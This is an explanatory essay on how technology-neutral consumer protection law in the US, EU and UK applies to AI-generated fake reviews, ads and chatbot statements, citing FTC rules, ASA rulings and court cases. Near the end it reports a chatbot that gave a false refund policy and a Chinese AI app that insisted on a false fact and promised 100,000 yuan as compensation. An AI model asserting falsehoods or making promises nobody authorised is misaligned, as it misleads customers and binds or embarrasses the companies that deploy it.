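# How technology-neutral consumer protection law has handled AI-generated content

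## What the law asks, and why it does not ask who or what wrote the words

Consumer protection law governs how businesses treat their customers. Much of it concerns persuasion, including advertisements, price claims, product reviews, and salespeople's promises that the small print contradicts. Since about 2023, a growing share of this material has come from generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. When it misleads someone, regulators and courts in the United States and Europe have mostly applied decades-old laws that do not mention AI.

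Consumer protection laws can cover AI-generated content because legislators drafted them in technology-neutral terms, so a business's duties do not depend on the technology it uses. The main consumer statutes use an effect-based test, in which a court or regulator considers the likely effect of a statement or practice on consumers, including whether it would mislead or injure them. By contrast, origin-based rules, such as the duties to label AI-made images that the EU and some US states have enacted, apply because AI made the content.

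### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The central US provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In its Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC (1983) drew three elements of deception from several decades of cases. First, the business must have said, left out or done something that is likely to mislead people. Second, the FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, which means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

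"Likely" means that the FTC does not have to find anyone who actually fell for the claim. It looks at the net impression of the whole advertisement, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. Because a reading must be reasonable, sellers are not liable for far-fetched ones. In a 1963 decision, the commissioners observed that a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that an American bakery does not deceive them by selling it. It is enough, however, to mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. When a seller targets a group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message. It presumes that a claim is material if it is express or concerns health, safety, cost or whether the product works.

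The law does not require proof of who wrote the words or of the writer's state of mind. The FTC has applied the same principles to encyclopedia salesmen, television commercials and a mouthwash label.

Unfairness is a separate ground, and a seller can be unfair without misleading anybody. The FTC (1980) set out three conditions in a policy statement: the injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The injury is usually financial. Unwarranted risks to health and safety can count, and so can a small harm to a very large number of people, but emotional harm ordinarily does not. By its own account (FTC, 2003), the agency spent the 1970s using unfairness to legislate against whatever it considered contrary to public policy. Congress objected, and the cost-benefit test followed, first as policy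 and from 1994 as statute. The agency hardly used unfairness for the rest of that decade.

Every state also has its own consumer statute, and many follow the wording of Section 5 so closely that lawyers call them "little FTC Acts". The Massachusetts legislature, for example, told its courts to take guidance from the FTC's and the federal courts' readings of Section 5. The state laws matter for AI cases chiefly because most of them let both the attorney general and individual consumers sue, while private citizens cannot sue under Section 5. They also differ in substance. A Texas consumer suing over a deceptive statement must show that he or she relied on it. Connecticut courts still apply an older unfairness standard that covers immoral or unscrupulous conduct, a factor the FTC dropped in 1980 because it added almost nothing to the others.

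### The European test

The European Union's counterpart is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Member states must write a directive into national law, as Italy did in its Consumer Code. The general ban covers practices that fall short of professional diligence, roughly the care expected of an honest trader in the field, and that distort or are likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.

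Most disputes about content involve the more specific provisions against misleading practices. A misleading action gives false information about a listed point, such as the product's main characteristics, price or expected results, or deceives consumers about one through its overall presentation, even if every fact is correct. A misleading omission leaves out, hides or obscures information that the average consumer needs. The directive deals separately with aggressive practices, which work by harassment, coercion or undue influence. In each case the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. This covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or get rid of a product, including decisions to do nothing.

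The average consumer is a legal construct, someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The legislators added that the test is not statistical and that judges must use their own judgement. Judges can order a trader to stop a practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. They can also require the trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader does not.

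The European Union later amended the definitions, in a text consolidated in May 2022, to include digital services and digital content in the meaning of "product". It also defined the "ranking" of products in explicitly technology-neutral terms, as their relative prominence "irrespective of the technological means used".

### One review, written twice

Suppose a company sells an air purifier on its own website. The product page has a five-star review by "Dana R.", who reports six months of use and a son whose asthma has almost cleared up. Dana R. does not exist. A marketing assistant either wrote the review or asked a chatbot for an enthusiastic one that mentions asthma and pasted in the result.

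Under the US test, the review represents that a real customer exists, that she used the purifier and that it helped her son. All of this is false, and people reasonably take a customer review to be a customer's account. The claims are express and concern health and whether the product works, so the FTC would presume that they are material. The company also cannot defend the star rating as only an opinion, because the FTC treats opinions as actionable when they are not honestly held, and no customer exists to hold this one. The review is deceptive in both versions, regardless of how the assistant produced the text.

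EU law leads to the same result. The company is a trader, and the review is a commercial communication that promotes a product, contains false information about the results to expect, and is likely to persuade the average consumer to buy. That makes it a misleading action. A court would not need this analysis, though, because since 2022 the directive's list of practices that are always unfair has included submitting false consumer reviews, or commissioning another "legal or natural person" to submit them. A language model is neither kind of person, but that doesn't matter here because the company submitted the review itself.

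The FTC had to distinguish a review's origin from its effect when it drafted its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The first version would have prohibited reviews and testimonials by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations objected that this would catch satire and other harmless speech, and the FTC conceded that it might also catch virtual influencers, computer-generated characters who promote products without necessarily fooling anyone. The final rule therefore prohibits a material misrepresentation that the reviewer exists. The trade press article *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (NutraIngredients-USA, 2024) gives AI-generated fake reviews as the obvious example, but fake reviews written by people break the rule in the same way.

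To justify the rule, the FTC cited reports that generative AI tools make fake reviews easier to write as part of its evidence that such reviews are widespread. But its estimate of the harm did not depend on who or what wrote them. The FTC relied on an experiment in which fake reviews cost shoppers 12 cents of every dollar they spent. It used this result to estimate an annual gain to consumers of between $6.64 billion and $17.52 billion, depending on how much revenue it assumed products with manipulated reviews bring in.

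Suppose that Dana R. is real, that her son is breathing more easily, and that she had a chatbot write up her experience because she hates writing. Her review misleads nobody about anything that matters to a purchase. A rule based on whether AI wrote the text would apply to her review but not to the one the assistant typed by hand.

Technology-neutral law does not necessarily work well in practice. The European consumer federation BEUC complained in *Turning Stars into Trust* (2025) that EU law only partly addresses fake reviews and that enforcement is insufficient and inconsistent. That complaint applies as much to fake reviews written by people as to those generated by AI.

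### Speakers, intentions and warnings

The invented review was an easy case because a person chose the words and published them. It is less obvious who made the statement when a shopper asks the chat window on the company's site about refunds and gets a wrong answer that no employee saw first. The provider, which makes or runs the AI system, and the deployer, which uses the system to deal with its customers, may be different companies, each with a motive to blame the other. The EU definition of a trader includes anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf, which fits an employee or a sales agent better than it fits software. Still, the shopper will reasonably take an answer on the shop's website as the shop's answer, and an effect-based test gives a court good reason to start from that view.

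Consumer protection law is harder to apply to a provider's own general-purpose chatbot, because a false answer may have nothing to do with anything the provider advertises. The chatbot service has itself been a product in EU law since the 2022 amendments, so the provider is at least supplying a product. It is debatable whether each answer is "directly connected" with that supply, as the definition of a commercial practice requires. A company may also be involved less directly, by supplying a tool that other people use to deceive. That was the FTC's theory against Rytr, whose writing software would generate reviews on request.

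Intention raises its own difficulties. A hallucination, meaning false or invented content that an AI system presents as fact, is a statement that nobody decided to make. For basic liability this matters less than one might expect, since neither the US deception test nor an EU order to stop depends on intention. But the state of mind of the people involved comes back in at least three places:

- **Penalties.** To win civil penalties for breach of the reviews rule, the FTC must show actual knowledge that the conduct was unfair or deceptive and prohibited, or knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply.
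- **Bought reviews.** A business that buys fake reviews is liable under the rule only if it knew or should have known that they were fake. The warning signs in the record include vague or odd wording, unnatural language and references to the wrong product. A competent language model would avoid most of them, so AI may leave the test untouched and still make it harder to prove a breach.
- **Materiality.** The presumption that express claims are material rests partly on a guess about motive, namely that a business which pays to promote something believes consumers care about it. Nobody can draw that inference from a sentence that a model generated for one customer. The FTC could still prove materiality from the subject matter or from consumers' evidence, so what it loses is a shortcut.

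Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and US regulators have long been sceptical of such notices. In 1983 the FTC cautioned that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. It cited the Listerine case, in which the maker said the product could not completely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them. But a disclosure does work when consumers cannot avoid it. In another case, the FTC excused a misleading contest headline because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text that corrected it.

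The Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, took a strict line on warnings when it opened a case against the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek in June 2025. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”* (2025) describes a chat window whose only caution was the phrase "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The authority alleged that this warning was too vague and too hard to find, but had reached no decision at that stage. Unlike the fine-print corrections in older cases, a standing notice that any AI answer may be wrong doesn't help readers identify which claims to doubt.

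Arnold & Porter's law firm commentary *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC has brought Section 5 actions over false claims that a product uses AI and exaggerated claims about what the AI can do. These cases are mostly not relevant to AI-generated content because they involve ordinary false advertising for a product that happens to be software. The FTC's success in them shows that it can police the marketing of AI, but it does not show how a court would treat something that an AI system generated, which is the harder question.

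### How much each kind of decision proves

The decisions about AI outputs differ a great deal in legal force, and commentators often quote them as if they did not.

A litigated judgment comes closest to settling a legal question, because both sides argued and a judge or tribunal found the facts and applied the law. An appellate decision binds the courts below it, while a small-claims ruling binds only the two parties, though others may find it persuasive.

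Self-regulators such as the UK's Advertising Standards Authority apply a code that the advertising industry wrote. Their rulings are useful evidence of how experienced adjudicators judge real advertisements, but they are not precedents for a court. The European Union encouraged such bodies in its directive and provided that anyone who complains to one keeps the right to go to court.

A consent order is a settlement that binds a company without a trial or an admission of liability. In the accompanying complaint, the commissioners say they have reason to believe the company broke the law, but no judge has tested the evidence, and the company may have signed because settling was cheaper than litigating. The order is therefore good evidence of what the agency believes and what one company would accept. Commitments, which are binding promises that end an investigation without a finding, are even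 weaker evidence of whether anyone broke the law. They can be more informative about remedies, since they may specify the wording and placement of a warning that a regulator accepted.

A complaint in a lawsuit consists of allegations. A judge who refuses to dismiss it has decided only that the alleged facts, if proven, would amount to a breach.

Legally weak documents do gain authority over time, though, and a familiar principle may trace back to a settlement. The FTC's 1983 statement cites consent agreements and complaints alongside decided cases. During the reviews rulemaking, a trade association objected that several of the cases cited as evidence rested on allegations alone. The FTC replied that a complaint can be evidence of how common a practice is even if it lacks some of the details.

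The FTC describes its policy statements as the Commission's view of how it approaches the use of its authority. They do not bind courts, but their content can become law, as it did in 1994 when Congress wrote the core of the 1980 unfairness test into the statute. A draft statement has less legal weight than a final one. The draft that the FTC published for comment in July 2026, on AI companies that steer answers toward undisclosed aims, describes what the agency would like the law to be able to do. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter expect challenges to it on points ranging from the meaning of "accuracy" to the First Amendment.

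### The argument over neutral law

The argument for neutral drafting dates back at least to the 1914 FTC Act. As the FTC explained in 1980, Congress framed the act in general terms because any list of unfair practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. The committee report called the work of defining them "an endless task". The same reasoning applies to AI. A statute that banned only fake reviews written by large language models would not cover those written by people or by later kinds of software.

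Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, pointed out that advocates of technology neutrality use the phrase in several senses, and asked whether it achieves what legislators want. Some people mean that the same conduct should get the same treatment in any medium. Others mean that the state should not favour one product over another, or simply that a law should last. These aims can conflict. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, argued that legislators should abstract from particular technologies as far as the law stays durable and still gives people enough certainty about what it requires. Very general words last well but give little certainty, so Koops recommended combining abstract rules with concrete ones and reviewing the mixture periodically. Consumer law already does roughly this, with a broad ban supplemented by specific lists and rules.

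Critics reply that lawmakers who draft in general terms still have the technology of their time in mind. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, makes this case about the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, whose duties on accuracy and erasure are difficult and perhaps impossible to apply to generative AI. A company cannot correct one fact inside a trained model the way it can correct an entry in a database.

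The same dispute appears in writing on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. According to *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, the Act became more durable where its drafters departed from neutrality and wrote specific provisions for general-purpose models. The think tank CERRE (2025) worries instead that parts of the Act will lock in today's technology and business arrangements. Even ITIF, a Washington think tank committed to neutrality, accepts in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023) that lawmakers can and should address risks that only AI poses.

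An important question for consumer law is whether AI causes harms that the law's general wording cannot cover. That wording seems better able to cover falsehoods told in private chatbot conversations than it might appear. The deception test developed largely around advertisements that thousands of people saw in identical form, whereas a chatbot may tell each user a different falsehood. But door-to-door sellers also told each customer something different, and the FTC dealt with them by taking testimony from the consumers who had heard the pitch.

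Harm that doesn't involve a purchase is a more serious problem. The EU directive requires a practice to bear on a transactional decision, and the US unfairness standard ordinarily does not count emotional injury. A conversation that leaves someone worse off without selling them anything fits neither test well. However, the FTC allowed in 1980 that emotional effects might matter in an extreme case with clear tangible injury.

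Some of the wording was also written with a human seller in mind. An EU court deciding whether a practice is aggressive considers whether the trader exploited a misfortune "of which the trader is aware". A salesman who hears that a customer's husband has just died is aware of it, but if she tells a chatbot instead and it adjusts its sales pitch, it is not clear that anyone at the company is aware of the death.

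## Advertising rulings on AI-made images and videos

Since 2023 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, has ruled on a series of ads whose pictures, video or wording came from AI or automated advertising software. In each ruling it describes the ad, gives the advertiser's defence and names the rules the ad broke.

### The ASA and its code

The UK advertising industry created the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961 to write its code. Along with CAP, it created the ASA to be CAP's "judiciary and police force", as CAP's chair put it in the ASA's *Annual Report 2025*.

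Most of the code's rules on misleading ads derive from consumer statute. They were first based on the 2008 regulations that carried the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into UK law, and since April 2025 on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which replaced those regulations. Advertisers must also hold evidence for their objective claims. The rest of the code goes further than consumer law. Ads must be socially responsible, must not cause serious or widespread offence and must not include gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, whether or not they mislead anybody or sell anything. The code also has separate rules for gambling, medicines, e-cigarettes and environmental claims. Many of the AI cases fall under these additional rules, so they are of limited help in predicting how a court would apply the deception test.

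The ASA stated its position on AI in guidance published in June 2026. According to its *AI and Deepfakes*, the advertising code is media-neutral and applies however an advertiser made the content. Advertisers who use AI tools are responsible for the output and should check it for stereotypes and misleading claims before publishing. As *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explains, the code covers ads but not the products in them, so the ASA can decide whether an ad exaggerates what a chatbot does but cannot rule on what the chatbot tells its users.

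### A toy puppy and a cobbler

In January 2026 a Lithuanian-registered company trading as WiggyDog advertised a robotic toy dog on Meta's platforms. The video showed a white puppy and a brown one wagging their tails, climbing out of a toy box and licking someone's hand. A voice-over, supposedly by a grandmother, said that the toy had fooled a neighbour who was a vet, that it sat on command and that owning it was "like having a real puppy". Twenty-two people complained that the ad exaggerated the toy's appearance and abilities. The company told the ASA that it had withdrawn the ad and was reviewing its compliance procedures, but sent no evidence about the toy.

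The ASA wrote that the scenes appeared to be of "real and/or AI-generated puppies" and did not determine which. It did not need to, because the ad claimed that the toy looked and behaved like a live dog and the company had no evidence for this. The ad therefore broke the rules on misleading advertising, substantiation and exaggeration. Film of a live puppy would have misled buyers as much as generated film, because neither shows the toy.

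STV News was more definite about the footage, calling it an AI video in *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled*. It also reported that ITV News had found similar posts for the toy under the names Wuffy, Wiggy and Waggy. In *Wuffy and Other AI Dogs*, the US watchdog Truth in Advertising examined a Wuffy ad in which the puppy shrank to the size of a coffee mug and grew to half the size of a little girl in the ad, and a squeak played when the narrator mentioned barking. Buyers complained on a review site that they received something more like a small squeaky toy.

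These are good reasons to think the video is AI-generated. A regulator enforcing a rule based on a video's origin would have to rely on such clues, which should become rarer as video models improve. The ASA's approach avoids this problem, but only because the code puts the burden of proof on the advertiser. If the ASA had needed to prove the claims false, it would have had to buy a toy and test it.

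The ASA did form a view about AI in the case of Henry's Boots, an online shop whose Facebook ad and website it saw in November 2024. "Henry" wrote that he had made boots by hand for over thirty years, sometimes working 80 hours a week, and was now closing his workshop with up to 80% off. A newspaper front page carried the headline "Henry's final farewell", and photographs showed a man at a workbench. In *Person(s) Unknown*, the ASA said it understood that the images were AI-generated and that Henry was not a real person. The ASA brought the challenge itself, without a complaint, and whoever ran the shop never replied.

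Henry, the invented cobbler, resembles Dana R., the invented purifier customer, and the ASA handled the case by checking the shop's claims. It had seen no evidence that Henry made the boots by hand, that the business was closing or that the promised lifetime guarantee existed, so it found all three claims misleading. The site also quoted prices without giving the seller's address, which is a misleading omission under the code. The ASA told the shop not to mislead people about how its products were made or whether it was closing. It gave no instruction about AI pictures, and a stock photograph of a real shoemaker would presumably have led to the same result. The AI images seem to have mattered mainly as a warning sign that prompted the ASA to look more closely.

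The ASA reasoned in the same way in *Glow Up LLC*, a ruling on Maxxing, an app that scores users' faces and prescribes a routine to improve them. One of the two ads, seen in May 2026, showed a teenage boy's "attractiveness" score rising from 39 to 93. Both ads appeared to use different people for "before" and "after", and the company did not answer the ASA's questions. The ASA treated the pictures as factual claims about what the app achieves and found them misleading for lack of evidence, without asking how the company had made them. It also found that the ads exploited young people's insecurities about their looks, which breached the rule on social responsibility.

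### Offence, and people who do not exist

The other main group of rulings concerns complaints that sexualised images were offensive or harmful. The earliest involved an ad for AI Mirror, an AI photo editor from Polyverse. The ad showed a woman bent forward in tight shorts, which were pulled up to expose part of her buttocks. She was a real woman whose face looked like a Japanese cartoon, and the caption read "Try this Ai effect". The only complaint came from a player who saw the ad in the mobile game Pocket Champs in September 2023.

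In *Polyverse Inc*, the ASA found that the ad presented a woman as a sexual object, was likely to cause serious and widespread offence, and was unsuitable for any game. The ASA's 2026 guidance cites the case to show that AI-generated images can break the code like any others. The AI effect played some part in the reasoning, since the ASA thought that offering a woman's image to be edited and altered helped to objectify her. Her pose would probably have led to the same ruling without the AI effect.

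An ad for PixVideo, an AI video maker, drew eight complaints after it appeared on YouTube in January 2026. It showed a young woman with a red scribble over her midriff, then the same woman with bare skin where the scribble had been, including under her shorts. The text read "Erase anything", followed by a heart-eyes emoji. Saeta Tech, the app's maker, accepted the criticism of the ad but told the ASA that its terms prohibited nude content, that automated filters blocked such images and that the app was not designed to remove clothing.

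The ASA upheld the complaints in March 2026, although it accepted that the app did not let users make nude images. It ruled that viewers would understand from the ad that they could digitally undress a woman, and that the ad condoned doing so without her consent. If the company's account is right, it advertised a function the app lacks, which would ordinarily also raise a question of misleading advertising. The complainants had not raised that point, and the ASA decided the case on harm and offence alone.

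The same month, the chatbot app SoulTalk ran a TikTok ad with five AI-generated pictures of female characters. The advertiser had cropped them, but the poses strongly implied a sexual act, and the text invited viewers to accept or decline a photo from an "AI assistant". One person complained, and the company did not reply. The ASA found that the ad treated the women as "content to be selected and used, rather than as people", although none of them existed. The rule on gender stereotypes protects the audience and women in general, so an ad can break it without showing a real woman.

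With narrow exceptions, UK gambling ads may not give a significant role to anyone who is, or seems to be, under 25. In September 2026, the ASA found that the betting brand Midnite had broken this rule with an AI-generated character who looked too young (Evans, 2026, *ASA upholds complaint against Midnite over AI-generated character in TikTok ad*). The affiliate that made the ad had argued that the man was not real and so had no age (Tupikova, 2026, *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character*). The ASA answered that his "casual and youthful presentation" was what counted. The affiliate's argument is a reasonable reading of the words "is under 25", but it fails because the rule also covers anyone who seems to be. A rule based only on actual age would have left a gap for AI-made characters.

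### What an AI label can cure

Midnite had lost an earlier case over a video that it had labelled as AI-generated. In May 2025 it posted on X a deepfake video (a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person) of the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold giving a farewell speech to his Liverpool teammates. The video carried the words "ai-generated parody", and the company added in a follow-up post that all voices and likenesses were fictional. Two people, one of them a researcher at the University of Bristol, complained to the ASA that the footballer was likely to appeal strongly to under-18s. The ASA agreed and found a breach of the gambling rules, as the law firm Wiggin recounts in *Your ‘editorial’ content may well be an ‘advert’*.

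The label was accurate, but it did not help the advertiser because the complaint was not about deception. A parody of Alexander-Arnold can still appeal to teenagers who admire him.

A label can sometimes stop an AI-made ad from misleading people. The ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* notes that the UK has no blanket legal duty to disclose AI in ads. It recommends that advertisers ask whether the audience would be misled without a disclosure and, if so, whether the disclosure would clarify the ad's message or contradict it. An advertiser who uses AI to remove clutter from a background or improve the weather usually has nothing to disclose, since advertisers have long done the same with ordinary editing. A notice that a deepfake is a joke, or that an influencer is computer-generated, may prevent a false impression. But a notice does not fix an AI image that exaggerates how well a face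 cream works, because the claim about the cream is still false. Wiggin similarly advised after the WiggyDog ruling that a line such as "Ad contains AI-generated content" cannot reverse a misleading overall impression.

This is close to the FTC's older view of small print, and it suggests that a labelling duty and a rule against misleading ads serve different purposes. WiggyDog could have fully complied with a rule requiring AI-made videos to be labelled and still have convinced a grandparent that the toy tilts its head like a puppy.

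### When software writes or places the ad

In several recent cases, the advertiser's defence was that an automated tool was responsible. Large ad platforms now sell tools that use an advertiser's website, goals and budget to write headlines, choose pictures, pick the page a click leads to or decide where the ad appears. Not all of these tools are generative AI, but like generative AI, they make the company less directly involved in choosing the words or images its customers see.

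The ASA's clearest statement on this came in its ruling on Stripe & Stare, a clothing brand. It held that the brand was primarily responsible for ensuring its ad complied, even though Google's automated tools had produced it. The ad, which ran on a gaming website, showed a model with an unbuttoned top, and the ASA found that it presented her as a stereotypical sexual object when the product did not call for it.

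The same problem arose with text when a Google search in December 2024 returned an ad for the online pharmacy Phlo headlined "Weight loss Injections". All injectable weight-loss drugs are prescription-only in the UK, and the code forbids advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. Phlo said a Google tool had generated the headline automatically from the user's search term. Google said the tool takes its headlines from the advertiser's own website, and that advertisers choose whether to use it. In *Phlo Technologies Ltd*, the ASA upheld its own challenge to the ad without deciding between these accounts, just as it had not needed to decide where the puppies came from.

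A Google ad for the clothing retailer Superdry in June 2025 offered "a wardrobe that combines style and sustainability". Superdry said that automated software sent shoppers to different pages depending on their searches, and that the product pages gave the details behind the claim where it applied. The ASA's *Supergroup Internet Ltd* records this defence, but its assessment does not mention the software. The ASA thought consumers would take the ad to mean that Superdry's whole range did no harm to the environment over its life cycle. Superdry could show that 64% of the items it bought contained some sustainably sourced material, which falls well short of that claim. Hilton blamed a malfunction in a Google product that puts changing prices into search ads, but the ASA still ruled its room offers misleading, according to Gordons' *ASA Ruling in Crackdown on Availability of Advertised Hotel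 Prices* (2025).

There is a sensible case for this strictness, because the advertiser chose the tool, can switch it off and profits from the sales. If it could blame the software, nobody might be left to answer for the ad. The Polyverse case shows how easily that could happen. Polyverse said an agency had uploaded the ad independently and an ad network's algorithm had placed it in the game. The game's publisher said there were so many ads that a human could check them only after they had run. The network, AppLovin, pointed to its terms of use. Lewis Silkin's *In-game ad found to objectify women* (2023), a law firm's note on the case, remarks on the apparent lack of accountability among the parties. The ASA addressed this by directing its ruling at Polyverse.

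An advertiser can be held responsible for an ad even if it did not choose the tool that made it. Golden Vape sold e-cigarettes on eBay, and the price-comparison site Shoparade made a Google ad from one of its listings, although the advertising code bars e-cigarette ads from paid online space. Golden Vape had no relationship with Shoparade and did not know about the ad. eBay requires sellers to let third parties advertise their listings and offers no way to opt out. In *Golden Vape UK Ltd*, the ASA accepted all of this but still held the company responsible, as the marketer, alongside Shoparade.

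Holding a company responsible without fault is easier to accept when the worst immediate consequence is an instruction not to run the ad again. Regulators who seek money usually have to prove more, as the FTC must when it seeks civil penalties for fake reviews. These rulings are therefore good evidence that an ad can be misleading or harmful even when the company blames the software, but weaker evidence that a court would make a company pay for an ad it never saw.

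### What the ASA can do about it

The ASA cannot fine advertisers. It tells them not to run the ad again and publishes the ruling under the company's name. Its *Codes and rulings* pages also list advertisers that refuse to comply and cases it has referred to Trading Standards, the local authority services that enforce consumer law. Bad publicity matters to a company like Superdry, which has a brand to protect, but it seems unlikely to trouble the people behind Henry's Boots, whose site gave "Company details: on request" instead of saying who they were. The ASA passed that case and SoulTalk's to CAP's compliance team, but a ruling does not get refunds for people who bought the boots.

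Withdrawal also tends to come late. WiggyDog had already dropped its ad when it replied to the ASA, and Phlo had removed its own before the investigation began. The ASA bans an ad only in the form that people complained about, so a seller with cheap video tools can soon run a new version under another name.

Ad platforms have more practical leverage than the ASA. After the Polyverse complaint, AppLovin paused the app's ads and said that any new ones would need its approval before they ran, which was a tighter control than the ruling imposed. The ASA is trying to make such help routine through principles for platforms and other intermediaries, which it expected to formalise in 2026.

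In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law. Cartmell, in *The Advertising Brief*, a Clifford Chance newsletter, suggests that the oral-care company Zing may have got off lightly over its review claims because the complaint went to the ASA instead. The CMA enforces the same 2024 Act that the code's misleadingness rules now follow, so it could in principle impose a fine in a case like WiggyDog's without any new law about AI.

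### How common the problem is

Nobody can tell from the rulings how many AI-made ads mislead people. The ASA reports that it assessed "a growing number" of complaints about AI-generated advertising in 2025, but gives no count. Marketing-Interactive's *Misleading AI ad complaints on the rise, says ASAS* reports that the ASA's counterpart in Singapore counted seven such complaints among 379 pieces of feedback in 2025, more than double the total for 2023 and 2024 together. These numbers are too small to support much beyond the conclusion that complaints there grew quickly from a very low base.

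Formal rulings are a small and unusual selection of cases. In 2025 the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 ads, while figures in The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* imply just under 300 published rulings. All the rulings described here went against the advertiser, so they offer little evidence of where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI.

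Complaints also depend on someone noticing a problem, and a viewer who cannot tell that a puppy is AI-generated, and who never buys the toy, has no reason to complain. The ASA has partly made up for this by searching for problem ads itself. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects online ads, uses AI to flag those that may break the rules and passes them to human reviewers. The system scanned nearly 60 million ads in 2025 and led to 68 rulings, 23% of the total. It found the Phlo, Superdry, Hilton and Maxxing ads without a complaint from the public. Proactive work now takes up 45% of the ASA's regulatory effort, up from 5% in 2012.

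The same system can produce proper estimates of how many ads follow the rules. For a report on alcohol advertising, the ASA collected nearly 6,000 ads, all that the system could capture in early 2025, and found that 96% appeared to comply. A similar survey of AI-made ads would be much more informative than a list of rulings, but the ASA would first have to work out which ads were AI-made. It did not have to decide that in the WiggyDog case.

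## Court judgments on false statements by chatbots

An advertiser that loses before the ASA has to drop the ad. A company that loses in court may have to pay money, or face a fine if it repeats the statement, so it has more reason to argue that its chatbot's statements are not the company's. Courts and tribunals in Canada, China and Germany have ruled on that argument since 2024. They have rejected it when a customer-service chatbot gave false information about the company's own fares or staff, but have sometimes accepted it when the AI answers questions on any subject.

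### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's reply, a passenger who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and sent in the form on 17 November. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy excluded claims made after the trip. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that gave this policy correctly.

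Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He described the argument as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase often attributed to the airline itself. He replied that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and that an airline is responsible for everything on its website.

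Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust the page titled "Bereavement travel" more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. Finally, the airline relied on the wording of its tariff, but it never submitted the relevant pages.

Rivers decided the case under the common law of negligent misrepresentation, not a consumer statute. A claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement, and that the reliance caused a loss. An agency enforcing Section 5 would have less to prove, since the deception test requires neither carelessness nor an actual loss. But both tests depend on treating the chatbot's words as the company's, so the Moffatt decision's reasoning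 on that point is also relevant to Section 5.

The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, which an airline employee had quoted by phone as about $380 each way. In effect, Moffatt got the refund that the chatbot had described. It came to 650.88 Canadian dollars, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, so Moffatt seems to have lost ten dollars to a mistake in addition.)

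In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". The criticism is fair. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the software may well have been an older kind that returns prewritten answers. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, but without evidence about testing or monitoring he could not say what reasonable care would have involved. An airline with better lawyers might have argued that question more fully.

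### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025, a user of a Chinese general-purpose AI app asked it about applying to a college, and it gave him false information about one of the college's campuses. When he objected, the app repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 US dollars) if this was wrong. After he pasted in the admissions information from the college's own website, the app acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan. The fullest public account of the case is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报.

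The court decided the case in December 2025 or slightly earlier. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect. The lawyer Ivy Liang's date of January 2026 therefore cannot be right, though newspapers such as 浙江法治报 covered the case that month. Liang also describes the error as a wrong campus address, which is hard to reconcile with a dispute about whether the campus existed. The court had not published the text of the judgment by February 2026, so outsiders know its reasoning only through summaries and commentary.

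The court held that the app could not bind itself by its promise, because Chinese law lets only people and organisations make legally binding declarations. The court also held that the promise did not bind the company, because the company had not used the app to set or convey such an offer and had never indicated that it would stand by whatever the app generated. The court added that ordinary commercial practice gave the user no reason to rely on a promise that the software had produced at random.

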